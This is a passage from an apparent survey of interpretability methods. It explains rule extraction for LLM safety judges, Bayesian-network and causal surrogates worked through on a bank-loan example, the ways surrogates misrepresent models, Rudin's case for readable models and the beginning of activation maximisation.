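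1. For each text, another language model suggests concepts for and against the judgement.
2. A separate technique finds the words that influenced the judge, and a language model discards any concept that these words don't support.
3. GloVE groups similar concepts and gives each group a common label, after checking that the label fits.
4. It turns the labels into rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

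In one example, the judge wrongly classed a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads, even though it was about cooking.

On seven data sets, GloVE's rules agreed with Granite Guardian in 71 to 98 percent of cases and with LlamaGuard in 57 to 97 percent. An older method based on single words never beat GloVE on Granite Guardian, but it matched or beat GloVE on six of the seven data sets for LlamaGuard. Anyone applying a GloVE rule must also judge whether a text contains a concept such as "violent language", so two people could follow the same rule and reach different answers.

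Gajcin et al. then asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's decisions on ten texts. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60 percent of the time, and those given the word-based rules 58 percent. Gajcin et al. attribute the low scores to the rules being faithful but hard to understand. Low fidelity may also have contributed, because on the data set used in this study the rules matched Granite Guardian's decisions in only 74 percent of cases and LlamaGuard's in 60 percent.

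## What can a Bayesian network show about a model?

A Bayesian network can describe both how a model's output depends on its features and how the features depend on one another, while decision trees and rules describe only the first. The network is a directed graph without cycles. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it.

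### Four variables and their tables

Suppose the bank records whether each past borrower had a steady job, a high income and high debt, and whether they repaid. A network for these four variables might have three arrows:

steady job → income → repayment ← debt

Job and debt have no parents, so each needs only one probability. Half the borrowers have a steady job and half have low debt. The probability of a high income is 0.8 with a steady job and 0.2 without one. Repayment has two parents, so its table has four rows:

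| Income | Debt | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.95 |
| High | High | 0.80 |
| Low | Low | 0.70 |
| Low | High | 0.50 |

The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For a borrower who has a steady job, a high income and low debt, and who repays, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19. The network needs 8 probabilities, while a table of all 16 combinations needs 15. With 20 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents for each, the network needs at most 160 probabilities, while the full table needs more than a million.

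The missing arrows make this saving possible. The lack of an arrow from job to repayment means that the job adds no information about repayment once income and debt are known. Job and repayment can still be related. In this example, 82 percent of borrowers with a steady job repay, compared with 65.5 percent of the others, and the whole difference comes through income.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the values of the blanket, the rest of the network provides no further information about that variable. The blanket of repayment is income and debt. The blanket of income is job, repayment and debt. It includes debt because debt affects how strongly a default indicates a low income. Among borrowers who default, 86 percent of those with low debt have a low income, compared with 71 percent of those with high debt.

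### Putting the model's decision into the network

The analyst can turn the network into a surrogate for the model f by running applications through f and replacing repayment with f's decision. If f approves only applicants with a high income and low debt, the last table has a 1 in its first row and a 0 in the other three. The Markov blanket of the decision contains income and debt, the two features that f uses.

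The analyst can then calculate conditional probabilities. For example, the model approves 40 percent of applicants with a steady job and 10 percent of those without one, and 80 percent of the approved applicants have a steady job. Since f does not use the job, this difference in approval rates comes from the arrow between job and income, which describes the applicants. Only the arrows into the decision describe the model. In a town where jobs and incomes were unrelated, the two groups would have equal approval rates, but the decision's conditional probability table would stay the same.

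A network without the model's outputs contains only arrows of the first kind. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) learned a graph from the records of 891 Titanic passengers, with actual survival as the outcome. Sex, class and age were central in the graph, and the same features ranked highest in a Shapley analysis of a random forest. The forest learned from the same kind of records, so this agreement is unsurprising and doesn't show that the graph describes the forest. The graph would have been the same if the forest had predicted that everyone died. Their later paper, *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), adds diabetes data and sorts the features into consistent arguments for each outcome. The method still learns from recorded outcomes, and the paper leaves measures of fidelity to future work.

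### Learning the arrows

Analysts usually have to learn the graph from data. One approach uses tests of independence. *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures* (2018) describes a modern version of its first practical algorithm, called PC, which works roughly as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or once some of the other variables are known.
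3. Find each pair of unlinked variables with a common neighbour. If knowing the neighbour was not what made them independent, point both arrows at it.
4. Direct any remaining links for which only one direction avoids a cycle or a new pattern of the kind in step 3.

For the loan decisions, PC starts with six links. It removes debt's links to job and income because debt is independent of both. It also removes the link between job and decision because they are independent once income is known. Income and debt are now each linked to the decision but not to each other, and they are independent when the decision is unknown, so PC directs both links towards the decision. It leaves the link between job and income undirected because either direction fits the data.

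PC relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. Duplicate features violate this assumption. If the bank records both annual and monthly income, neither adds information about the decision once the other is known. PC can then remove the links between the decision and both features, so that the decision appears not to depend on income.

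Another approach gives each graph a score and searches for the best one. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

score = log-likelihood of the data − (ln n / 2) × (number of free probabilities)

Here n is the number of examples. An arrow from job to decision would double the decision's table from four rows to eight. With 1,000 applications, the four extra probabilities would add a penalty of 4 × 3.45 = 13.8 points without improving the fit, because income and debt already determine the decision.

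As with rule lists, the penalty can hide a rare pattern, such as the refusal of the 0.3 percent of applicants who live in one small town. With 1,000 applications, an arrow from town to decision would raise the log-likelihood by about 5 points, less than the penalty of 13.8. With 10,000, the arrow would raise it by about 51 points, more than the penalty of 18, so the best graph would include the arrow.

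Four variables can form 543 graphs without cycles, and ten can form more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best graph is NP-hard, so most programs use a greedy search. *Bayesian probabilistic models for corporate context* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time until no change improves the score. The search can therefore stop at a graph that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) covers 24 algorithms based on tests, 22 based on scores and 15 hybrids. The hybrids typically use tests to narrow the search and then compare scores.

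In 1968, Chow and Liu published a shortcut that allows each variable at most one parent. It calculates the mutual information of every pair, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It then links pairs in order from the highest value down, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the variables are connected. The analyst chooses one variable as the root and points the arrows away from it. This produces the best-fitting network of this shape, and with ten variables it requires comparing only 45 pairs.

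In the loan example, income and debt each share 0.31 bits of information with the decision, and job shares 0.28 bits with income. The algorithm finds the three correct links, but with job as the root it directs them as job → income → decision → debt, which makes debt a child of the decision instead of a parent. As a result, the tree gives applicants with a high income and low debt a 75 percent chance of approval, although the model approves them all. It also makes income and debt look related when they are independent. If the features affect the decision only in combination, the pairwise comparisons can miss them entirely.

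### What the arrows say about causes

If the arrow "job → income" is reversed, the network can still represent exactly the same probabilities, so the arrow doesn't establish that steady jobs raise incomes. *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009) notes that most scores rate such networks equally, so collecting more data of the same kind won't determine the arrow's direction.

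The learned graph is also likely to contain spurious arrows if an unobserved variable is a parent of observed ones, according to *Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010). For example, if an auditor's records leave out income, job and decision remain related whatever other variables the auditor takes into account. The graph then has an arrow from job to decision, even though f ignores the job.

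Interventions on the model's own inputs are much easier to interpret. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. If a clerk changes "no steady job" to "steady job" on 1,000 forms and leaves the rest alone, none of f's decisions change. If 1,000 applicants actually find steady jobs, more of them may be approved, but only if the jobs raise their incomes. If education leads to both steady jobs and high incomes, the new jobs alone may not change any decisions.

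The first prediction requires no theory of the labour market. As *CXPlain* (2019) points out, a model's inputs always come before its output, and nothing else influences that output if the hardware and software are deterministic. Janzing and colleagues show that setting some inputs x_T to chosen values has the average result

E[output | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The operator "do" means that someone sets the values rather than observing them. The other inputs, X_rest, keep their usual joint distribution whatever x_T is. In the loan example, the average is 0.25 whichever job value the clerk enters, while the observed approval rates are 0.4 and 0.1. The shuffling in permutation importance is also an intervention on the inputs. An analyst can apply the same idea to a surrogate by drawing each feature independently, as TREPAN does, so that relations among the features can't produce a false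 arrow into the decision. But the network then no longer describes real applicants, and the model may have to extrapolate.

Under strict conditions, changing a model's inputs does reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, start from the familiar case of ice cream and drownings. Raising ice-cream sales in a model raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream doesn't cause them. They prove that a feature's average effect on the prediction is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

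- the data contain every relevant variable
- none of the features is a consequence of the outcome
- the data are faithful to the causal graph
- the model reproduces the true probabilities precisely

A bank can check the second condition, but it is unlikely to know every influence on repayment. Cheng and colleagues also prove weaker results that allow for some kinds of unobserved causes but carry a risk of false positives.

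### Networks built over a model's internals

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built Bayesian networks from the internals of image classifiers. For each classifier, they trained three or four autoencoders, neural networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. Each autoencoder turned the activations at one layer into a set of simpler images, intended to show recognisable learned features such as heads. The training strongly favoured reconstructions that left the classifier's output unchanged.

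Harradon and colleagues then ran many pictures through the classifier, blanking out each compressed image with a probability of 0.1 and recording the effect on later layers. They intervened on the compressed images because changing raw activations directly could create combinations that no picture would produce. They averaged each compressed image into a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins to get the binary variables of the Bayesian network. They drew arrows to each variable from all those in the layer before it, rather than learning the arrows from data.

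Harradon and colleagues applied the method to three combinations of classifier and data set, and published a table of effects for one that detects pedestrians. They defined a variable's effect as the average change in the output's probability when the variable is set rather than left alone. The largest effect was 0.175. A variable that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007. This suggests that the detector hardly relies on seeing feet, but the descriptions "outline" and "feet" come from looking at example pictures. They did not report how well the Bayesian network predicted the classifier's outputs. Averaging each image also discards the position of whatever the image shows.

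### Networks built from predictions

The clearest global application needs nothing from the model except its predictions. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, studied image classifiers, whose input features are pixels. They described each image by human-labelled attributes, such as wing shape, and learned a graph of these attributes and the classifier's prediction. Their only restriction was that the prediction could not cause an attribute.

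Since the labels leave out much of what an image contains, they used Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes. Unlike a Bayesian network, the resulting graph can leave causal relationships undetermined, and it has no probability tables. A double-headed arrow between an attribute and the prediction means they share a hidden cause. An arrow from the attribute with a circle at its tail means the attribute may cause the prediction, but a hidden common cause is also possible.

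Sani and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The correct label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A neural network trained on the images reached 81 percent accuracy. When they left circles out of the list of attributes, FCI still marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. It connected rectangles to the prediction by a double-headed arrow, correctly indicating that something was missing from the list.

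They then used 3,538 photographs of birds in nine groups, which a neural network classified with 87 percent accuracy. To see which arrows were stable, they repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable possible causes, followed by tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier with about 75 percent accuracy, they used 239 chest X-rays and 100 resamples. Three of the seven findings in the radiologists' reports stood out: collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

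The X-ray result is weaker than it looks because Sani and colleagues chose healthy controls whose reports mentioned no findings, so any image with one of the seven findings had to come from a pneumonia patient. A classifier that recognised pneumonia by some other sign would therefore also give predictions related to these findings. FCI allows for such a hidden cause, and in some resamples it did not determine whether the three findings were causes. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment with real images had a known answer to check against. They suggest editing images realistically, for instance by adding an effusion, to see whether the prediction changes.

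### Networks for a single prediction

Moreira and colleagues learn a separate Bayesian network for each prediction. They make 300 copies of the input, change every feature slightly at random, run the copies through the model and learn a network from the results. If the network has more than ten variables, they show only the Markov blanket of the prediction. For one breast-cancer case with 30 features, the blanket contained six.

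They also use the network to judge whether a prediction is reliable. They rate a prediction as high confidence if the features point to the predicted class and that class has a probability close to 1. They tested this on a neural network that predicted diabetes with 74 percent accuracy. In the training data, about 87 percent of the correct diabetes predictions and 91 percent of the correct negative predictions were rated high confidence, but so were 76 percent of the false alarms and 74 percent of the missed cases. Small changes to an input show how close it is to the model's decision boundary, and a model can be wrong far from that boundary.

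In *Machine Learning Explanations by Surrogate Causal Models (MaLESCaMo)* (2023), Termine, Antonucci and Facchini plan to use causal surrogates to advise people such as a factory worker refused a loan by a bank. Telling him to earn more is of little use if he would have to change jobs to do so, because that might affect his application in other ways. Their procedure would learn the set of graphs that fit the model's decisions on similar applications, and an expert would choose one. The paper is a project description and reports no results.

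Some work uses causal graphs alongside the original model instead of as a surrogate for it. *Causal SHAP* (2025) runs the PC algorithm on the features and uses the resulting graph to adjust their Shapley values. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) joins three parts into one causal model: the black box, a causal model of human-readable concepts, and a mapping from those concepts to the black box's inputs.

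### Bins, tables and search

Most of these studies sort numerical values into bins, which can create false arrows. Suppose the bank's model requires an income above 40,000, but the analyst's upper bin starts at 30,000. Within that bin, applicants with steady jobs are more likely to earn over 40,000, so the model approves them more often. Job therefore still helps predict the decision when the binned income is known, so the graph gains an arrow from job to decision. In their first paper, Salgado and colleagues list the choice of bins among the limitations of their method.

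Finer bins reduce this error but enlarge the tables. If the decision has five parents with four bins each, its table has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, so 10,000 applications provide fewer than ten per row on average. The analyst can query f for more examples, but some combinations may never occur among real applicants. Sani and colleagues could not generate more labelled photographs in this way. They merged 312 bird attributes into 26 because many combinations were rare or absent, and they conditioned each independence test on at most four other variables.

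### How strong the evidence is

There is much less evidence for Bayesian networks as global surrogates than for trees and rules. Neither Harradon and colleagues nor Sani and colleagues report fidelity or a test with readers, while Bastani and colleagues reported both for their trees. Fidelity would be simple to measure for a network with probability tables by treating its most probable decision as its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a broader standard, which treats an explanation as a surrogate and judges it by its average error over a chosen set of causal questions about the model.

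People may also find the networks hard to use. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) observes that most end users find the networks' inner workings complicated and that the results can seem counter-intuitive, so the surrogate may itself need explaining.

An auditor who can query f can test more directly which features it uses by changing them, one at a time and in combination, and seeing whether the output changes. A Bayesian network is more useful for explaining why a feature the model ignores, such as a steady job, is still related to its decisions. It may also help an auditor who has only a fixed record of past decisions, although hidden common causes are then harder to rule out.

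## When does a surrogate misrepresent the model it copies?

Decision trees, rule lists and Bayesian networks share several weaknesses as surrogates because analysts train them to match a model's outputs and usually judge them by how well they match on average.

### Agreement on average

Suppose the bank's model approves applicants only if they have a high income, have low debt and are not self-employed. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have low debt, one in five is self-employed, and the three features are independent. A greedy surrogate tree limited to three leaves uses its two splits on income and debt because these reduce impurity most, so it approves everyone with a high income and low debt.

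The tree agrees with the model on 95 percent of applicants. The other 5 percent are the self-employed people with a high income and low debt (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05), and the tree is wrong about every one of them. Overall fidelity is an average over groups, weighted by their size:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

A tree whose errors were spread evenly across all applicants would have the same score. In general, if overall fidelity is F, the fidelity for a group that makes up a share w of the inputs can be as low as 1 − (1 − F)/w, or 0 if this is negative. With F = 0.95, a group's fidelity can be as low as 0.75 if the group makes up a fifth of the applicants, 0.5 if it makes up a tenth, and 0 if it makes up a twentieth.

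The model approves 25 percent of employees and none of the self-employed, while the tree approves 25 percent of both, so an auditor who examined the tree instead of the model would miss the unequal treatment. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that a surrogate reproduces such a difference in approval rates only if its average error (its output minus the model's) is the same in both groups. With approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the tree's average error is 0 for employees and 0.25 for the self-employed, so it understates the difference by 25 percentage points.

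Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average on four real data sets. Their global surrogates were shallow trees and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature. The gaps were largest for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, with groups defined by race. The gap there was 13.5 percentage points with the GAM and 11.5 with the tree. On the other three data sets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, it was never more than 1.5 points.

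The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority. Training the trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably narrow the fidelity gap between groups, and in one case the gap grew substantially. An auditor therefore has to calculate fidelity separately for each group. This requires no extra queries if the test inputs include group membership, but it only works for groups the auditor thinks to check.

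The choice of region can reverse the sign of a surrogate's coefficients. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on points that form two interlocking half-moons, then fitted linear surrogates to circular regions of different sizes around one point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest region and negative in smaller ones. The smaller regions generally allowed higher fidelity for a surrogate of the same complexity, but each surrogate described less of the network. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the region and the surrogate's complexity.

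A single simple surrogate can misrepresent the model for every group in the data. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, note that one model fitted to several equally large groups can produce an average that describes none of them. Suppose a model's risk score rises with age for half of the applicants and falls equally steeply for the other half. A linear surrogate that can't tell the halves apart gives age a coefficient of about zero.

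### Fidelity to the model and to the task

A surrogate can also match a model closely without capturing what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, a paper revised in 2026, tested this with linear surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers. The measure of fidelity was R²:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

This is 1 if the surrogate g matches the network f perfectly, and 0 if g does no better than always giving the network's average output. Replacing f(x) with the true value y gives the R² of any model on the task itself.

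On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. The surrogate predicted the true costs less well, with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on those costs. The linear model would therefore have been a better summary of how costs arise than the surrogate.

Least squares finds the linear model with the smallest error on the training data, so a linear copy of the network can't fit that data better. The size of the difference between the two linear models is harder to explain. If both were exact least-squares fits to the same large sample, a linear correction to the network would remove errors equal to 0.11 of the variance in costs. The network's errors total only 0.13, so this correction would raise its R² to 0.98. Sampling differences or an inexact fit probably account for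 part of the gap.

Eshbaugh's second real data set contained house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear surrogate on only the middle 80 percent of the income distribution, then also tested both on the poorest and richest 10 percent.

| Test inputs | Fidelity (R²) | Surrogate's prediction error compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.199 higher |
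| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.128 higher |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.086 lower |

The errors are root-mean-square errors against the true prices. Fidelity was almost the same for middle and high incomes, yet the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network at middle incomes and more accurately at high incomes. Fidelity therefore did not show where the network was less accurate than the surrogate. At low incomes fidelity fell sharply, so a fidelity score from middle incomes would have misled anyone who used the surrogate to describe the network at low incomes.

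Low fidelity at least shows that the surrogate has failed. In an artificial test, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of the curve y = x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98, but its linear surrogate had a fidelity of −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat.

### Repeated extractions

Two trees extracted from the same model can differ because each extraction draws different random inputs. Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees from their diabetes forest with their own method and ten with the older born-again method. For every pair of trees from the same method, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold.

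| Samples | Bastani and colleagues' method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Sampling inside each leaf helps, but even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between two trees. The born-again trees hardly benefited from the extra samples because few of those samples reach the lower leaves.

This measure can exaggerate the disagreement. If the bank's model considers only income and debt, one exact tree can split on income first and another on debt first. None of their corresponding internal nodes match, but the two trees make the same decision for every applicant. They may still give readers different impressions of the model, because people tend to treat the question at the top of a tree as the most important. An analyst can guard against this by extracting several trees and reporting only what they have in common.

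### The same outputs from different features

Even perfect agreement on real inputs does not show that a surrogate uses the same features as the model. If the bank records both annual and monthly income, the model may use only the annual figure and the tree only the monthly one. They agree on every applicant in the data, but if a new applicant enters the wrong monthly figure, the tree may change its decision while the model does not. Testing on inputs in which related features have inconsistent values can reveal the difference, although the model may then have to extrapolate.

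Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more serious example. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS risk scores that included race as a factor, and accused COMPAS of depending on race beyond what age and criminal history explain. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through those two features. Since both are correlated with race, including race in a linear model could partly compensate for nonlinear effects that the model can't represent. The coefficient for race would then describe a pattern in the scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

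### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, rather than with opaque models and surrogates. A surrogate is wrong wherever it differs from the model, and one that never differed would make the original unnecessary, because people could use the readable copy instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and Rudin argues that a person who can't tell which cases are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

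The second half of the dilemma assumes that the exact copy is readable, but it often isn't. Vidal and colleagues, and Lal and Mithal, found that exact copies of even small forests and networks can need hundreds of leaves or thousands of rules. A copy this large could replace the original but would be no easier to understand.

A bank that uses a surrogate to explain decisions to individual applicants can run each application through both models and withhold the surrogate's explanation if their decisions differ. But if the decisions agree, the applicant still doesn't know whether the original model reached its decision for the reason the surrogate gives.

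Rudin also raises practical objections. With a surrogate, someone looking for faults has two models to check instead of one. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of surveys contain at least one error. A judge who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

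The proposal would have little downside if readable models were just as accurate, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful features. One reason is that if the set of nearly equally good models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. In a 2018 credit-risk competition, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the opaque ones. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger improvements.

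Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban deploying an opaque model when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

### Systems already in use

An auditor of a deployed system usually cannot replace it. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that their owners keep secret. She places COMPAS in the second group because its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Outsiders can only study its outputs until a law or a court forces the company to publish it.

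A surrogate can be useful even if it is wrong in places. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes forest led them to a causal problem, which a physician confirmed, and this finding did not depend on the tree's accuracy elsewhere. But a model can be faulty even when its surrogate has no visible fault, as the case of the self-employed applicants shows. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be "manipulable", and an auditor should remember that someone can choose a surrogate to make a model look better than it is.

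### The accuracy of readable models

Recent evidence on tabular data supports Rudin in some cases but not on average. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that also includes terms for some pairs of features.

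After the researchers removed two features that could result from a diagnosis, the EBM's area under the curve was 0.8430. The ten models ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440, and the EBM was no more than 0.005 worse than any other, a margin the researchers had set in advance. Removing the two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models, so for this task the scores depended far more on which features were included than on which model was used.

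The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) covers many tasks and shows a clearer gap. It ranks models by Elo, a chess rating based on how often one competitor beats another. The best version of the EBM scored 1,292, and the leading neural network, RealMLP, scored 1,569. By the usual formula, this 277-point difference means RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83 percent of data sets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the benchmark also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each data set. The best method's error was on average 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's and 6.4 percent lower than RealMLP's.

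Opaque models have since pulled further ahead. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on a huge number of tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) lists one of these, TabFM, with a rating of 1,883, while RealMLP remains at 1,558. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,676 for its own foundation model, which ranks only 11th among 99 methods. But in the heart-attack study, the foundation model TabICL beat the EBM by just 0.001, so a high average ranking doesn't guarantee a useful gain on a particular task.

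*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant". A bank would compare the cost of a simple model's additional wrong decisions with the benefit of being able to read the model. In medicine, those wrong decisions may harm a patient's health. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

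### Images

Readable models lag further behind on images. One common design, the concept bottleneck model, rates an image on concepts people understand, such as whether it shows feathers, then classifies it from those ratings alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as "rarely competitive in practice" where accuracy is critical.

They also found that the concepts in several recent designs may have no influence on the result. These models take an image encoding z from an opaque network, multiply it by one matrix to obtain the concept ratings, and multiply the ratings by another to obtain the classes:

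W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z = Wz

The two steps therefore amount to a single linear classifier, W, which can work regardless of what the concepts mean. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, such a model still classified more than 85 percent of images correctly in a 100-class data set. To fix this, they add a nonlinear step before the ratings, so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy, and train the model to imitate a more accurate opaque classifier. This narrows the accuracy gap, but the network that produces z remains opaque.

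Rudin's counterexample is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training images and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are derived from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network has learned its own measure of similarity, which may differ from a person's.

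### The cost of replacement

Rudin accepts that readable models can take more work. Finding a short, accurate rule list or scoring system is a hard optimisation problem, someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations lack analysts with the right training. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time still costs less than a flawed model. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* adds that the massive investment already made in opaque models encourages companies to market explanations for them instead of replacing them.

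Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found that methods that search for the simplest structure take significantly longer to train. EBMs and methods that search for a formula usually did best at predicting numbers. For classification, which includes loan decisions, no method was consistently ahead, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which would win, so a bank would have to try several. Running the finished model can be much faster, though. In the heart-attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

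Replacing the model with a readable one still leaves some problems of interpretation. *No silver bullet* notes that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even readable models need explaining. For example, if a loan tree asks about income before debt, the path to refusal for an applicant with high income and high debt includes both conditions, although the high debt alone would have been enough. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate GAMs can give contradictory accounts of the same data, and that GAMs with few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. But a GAM makes the decisions itself, so its curves at least show an auditor the rules that apply to those groups.

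## How does activation maximisation find what a unit responds to?

Trees and rules work poorly on raw pixels because a single pixel means little on its own. Activation maximisation instead produces a whole picture that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network.

### Units and activations

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU to produce its activation. In convolutional networks that classify photographs, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different places in the image. If a channel responds to curves, one of its neurons responds to a curve in the top left corner and another to a curve in the centre.

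The analyst has to choose which activation to maximise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximise whole channels, but they also describe how to maximise a single neuron, an entire layer or one of the network's output classes.

For a class, the network first computes a score called a logit, z, and then converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities:

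P(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are only two classes, bee and wasp, with logits of 2 and 1. The probability of "bee" is 0.73. If the wasp logit falls to −3, the probability rises to 0.99, although the bee logit is still 2. A search for the highest probability may therefore find an image that looks unlike a wasp rather than one that looks like a bee. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising logits, though they think this may be because probabilities are harder to optimise.

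### Climbing the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights, whereas activation maximisation leaves them fixed and adjusts the input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write each step as

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the input, a is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The derivative ∂a/∂x gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The procedure is:

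1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to calculate the derivative for every pixel.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 1,000 times in Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments.

Suppose a unit has two inputs and the activation ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At the starting point (0.5, 0.2), its activation is 0.8 and the gradient is (2, −1). With η = 0.1, the next input is (0.7, 0.1), which gives an activation of 1.3. The activation can grow without bound, so the search needs a limit on the inputs. If the search starts at (0.1, 0.5) instead, the weighted sum is negative, so the activation and gradient are both 0 and the search can't move from that point.

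The activation of a unit deep inside a network has many local peaks, and starting from different noise can lead to different peaks. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, uses this variation to reveal several kinds of input that activate the same unit, but finds simple activation maximisation insufficient for medical images.

An analyst could also run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) points out that this requires suitable photographs and may leave the cause of the activation unclear. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters. If a search that starts from noise also produces grass, the grass probably contributes to the activation.

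### Why the plain version yields noise

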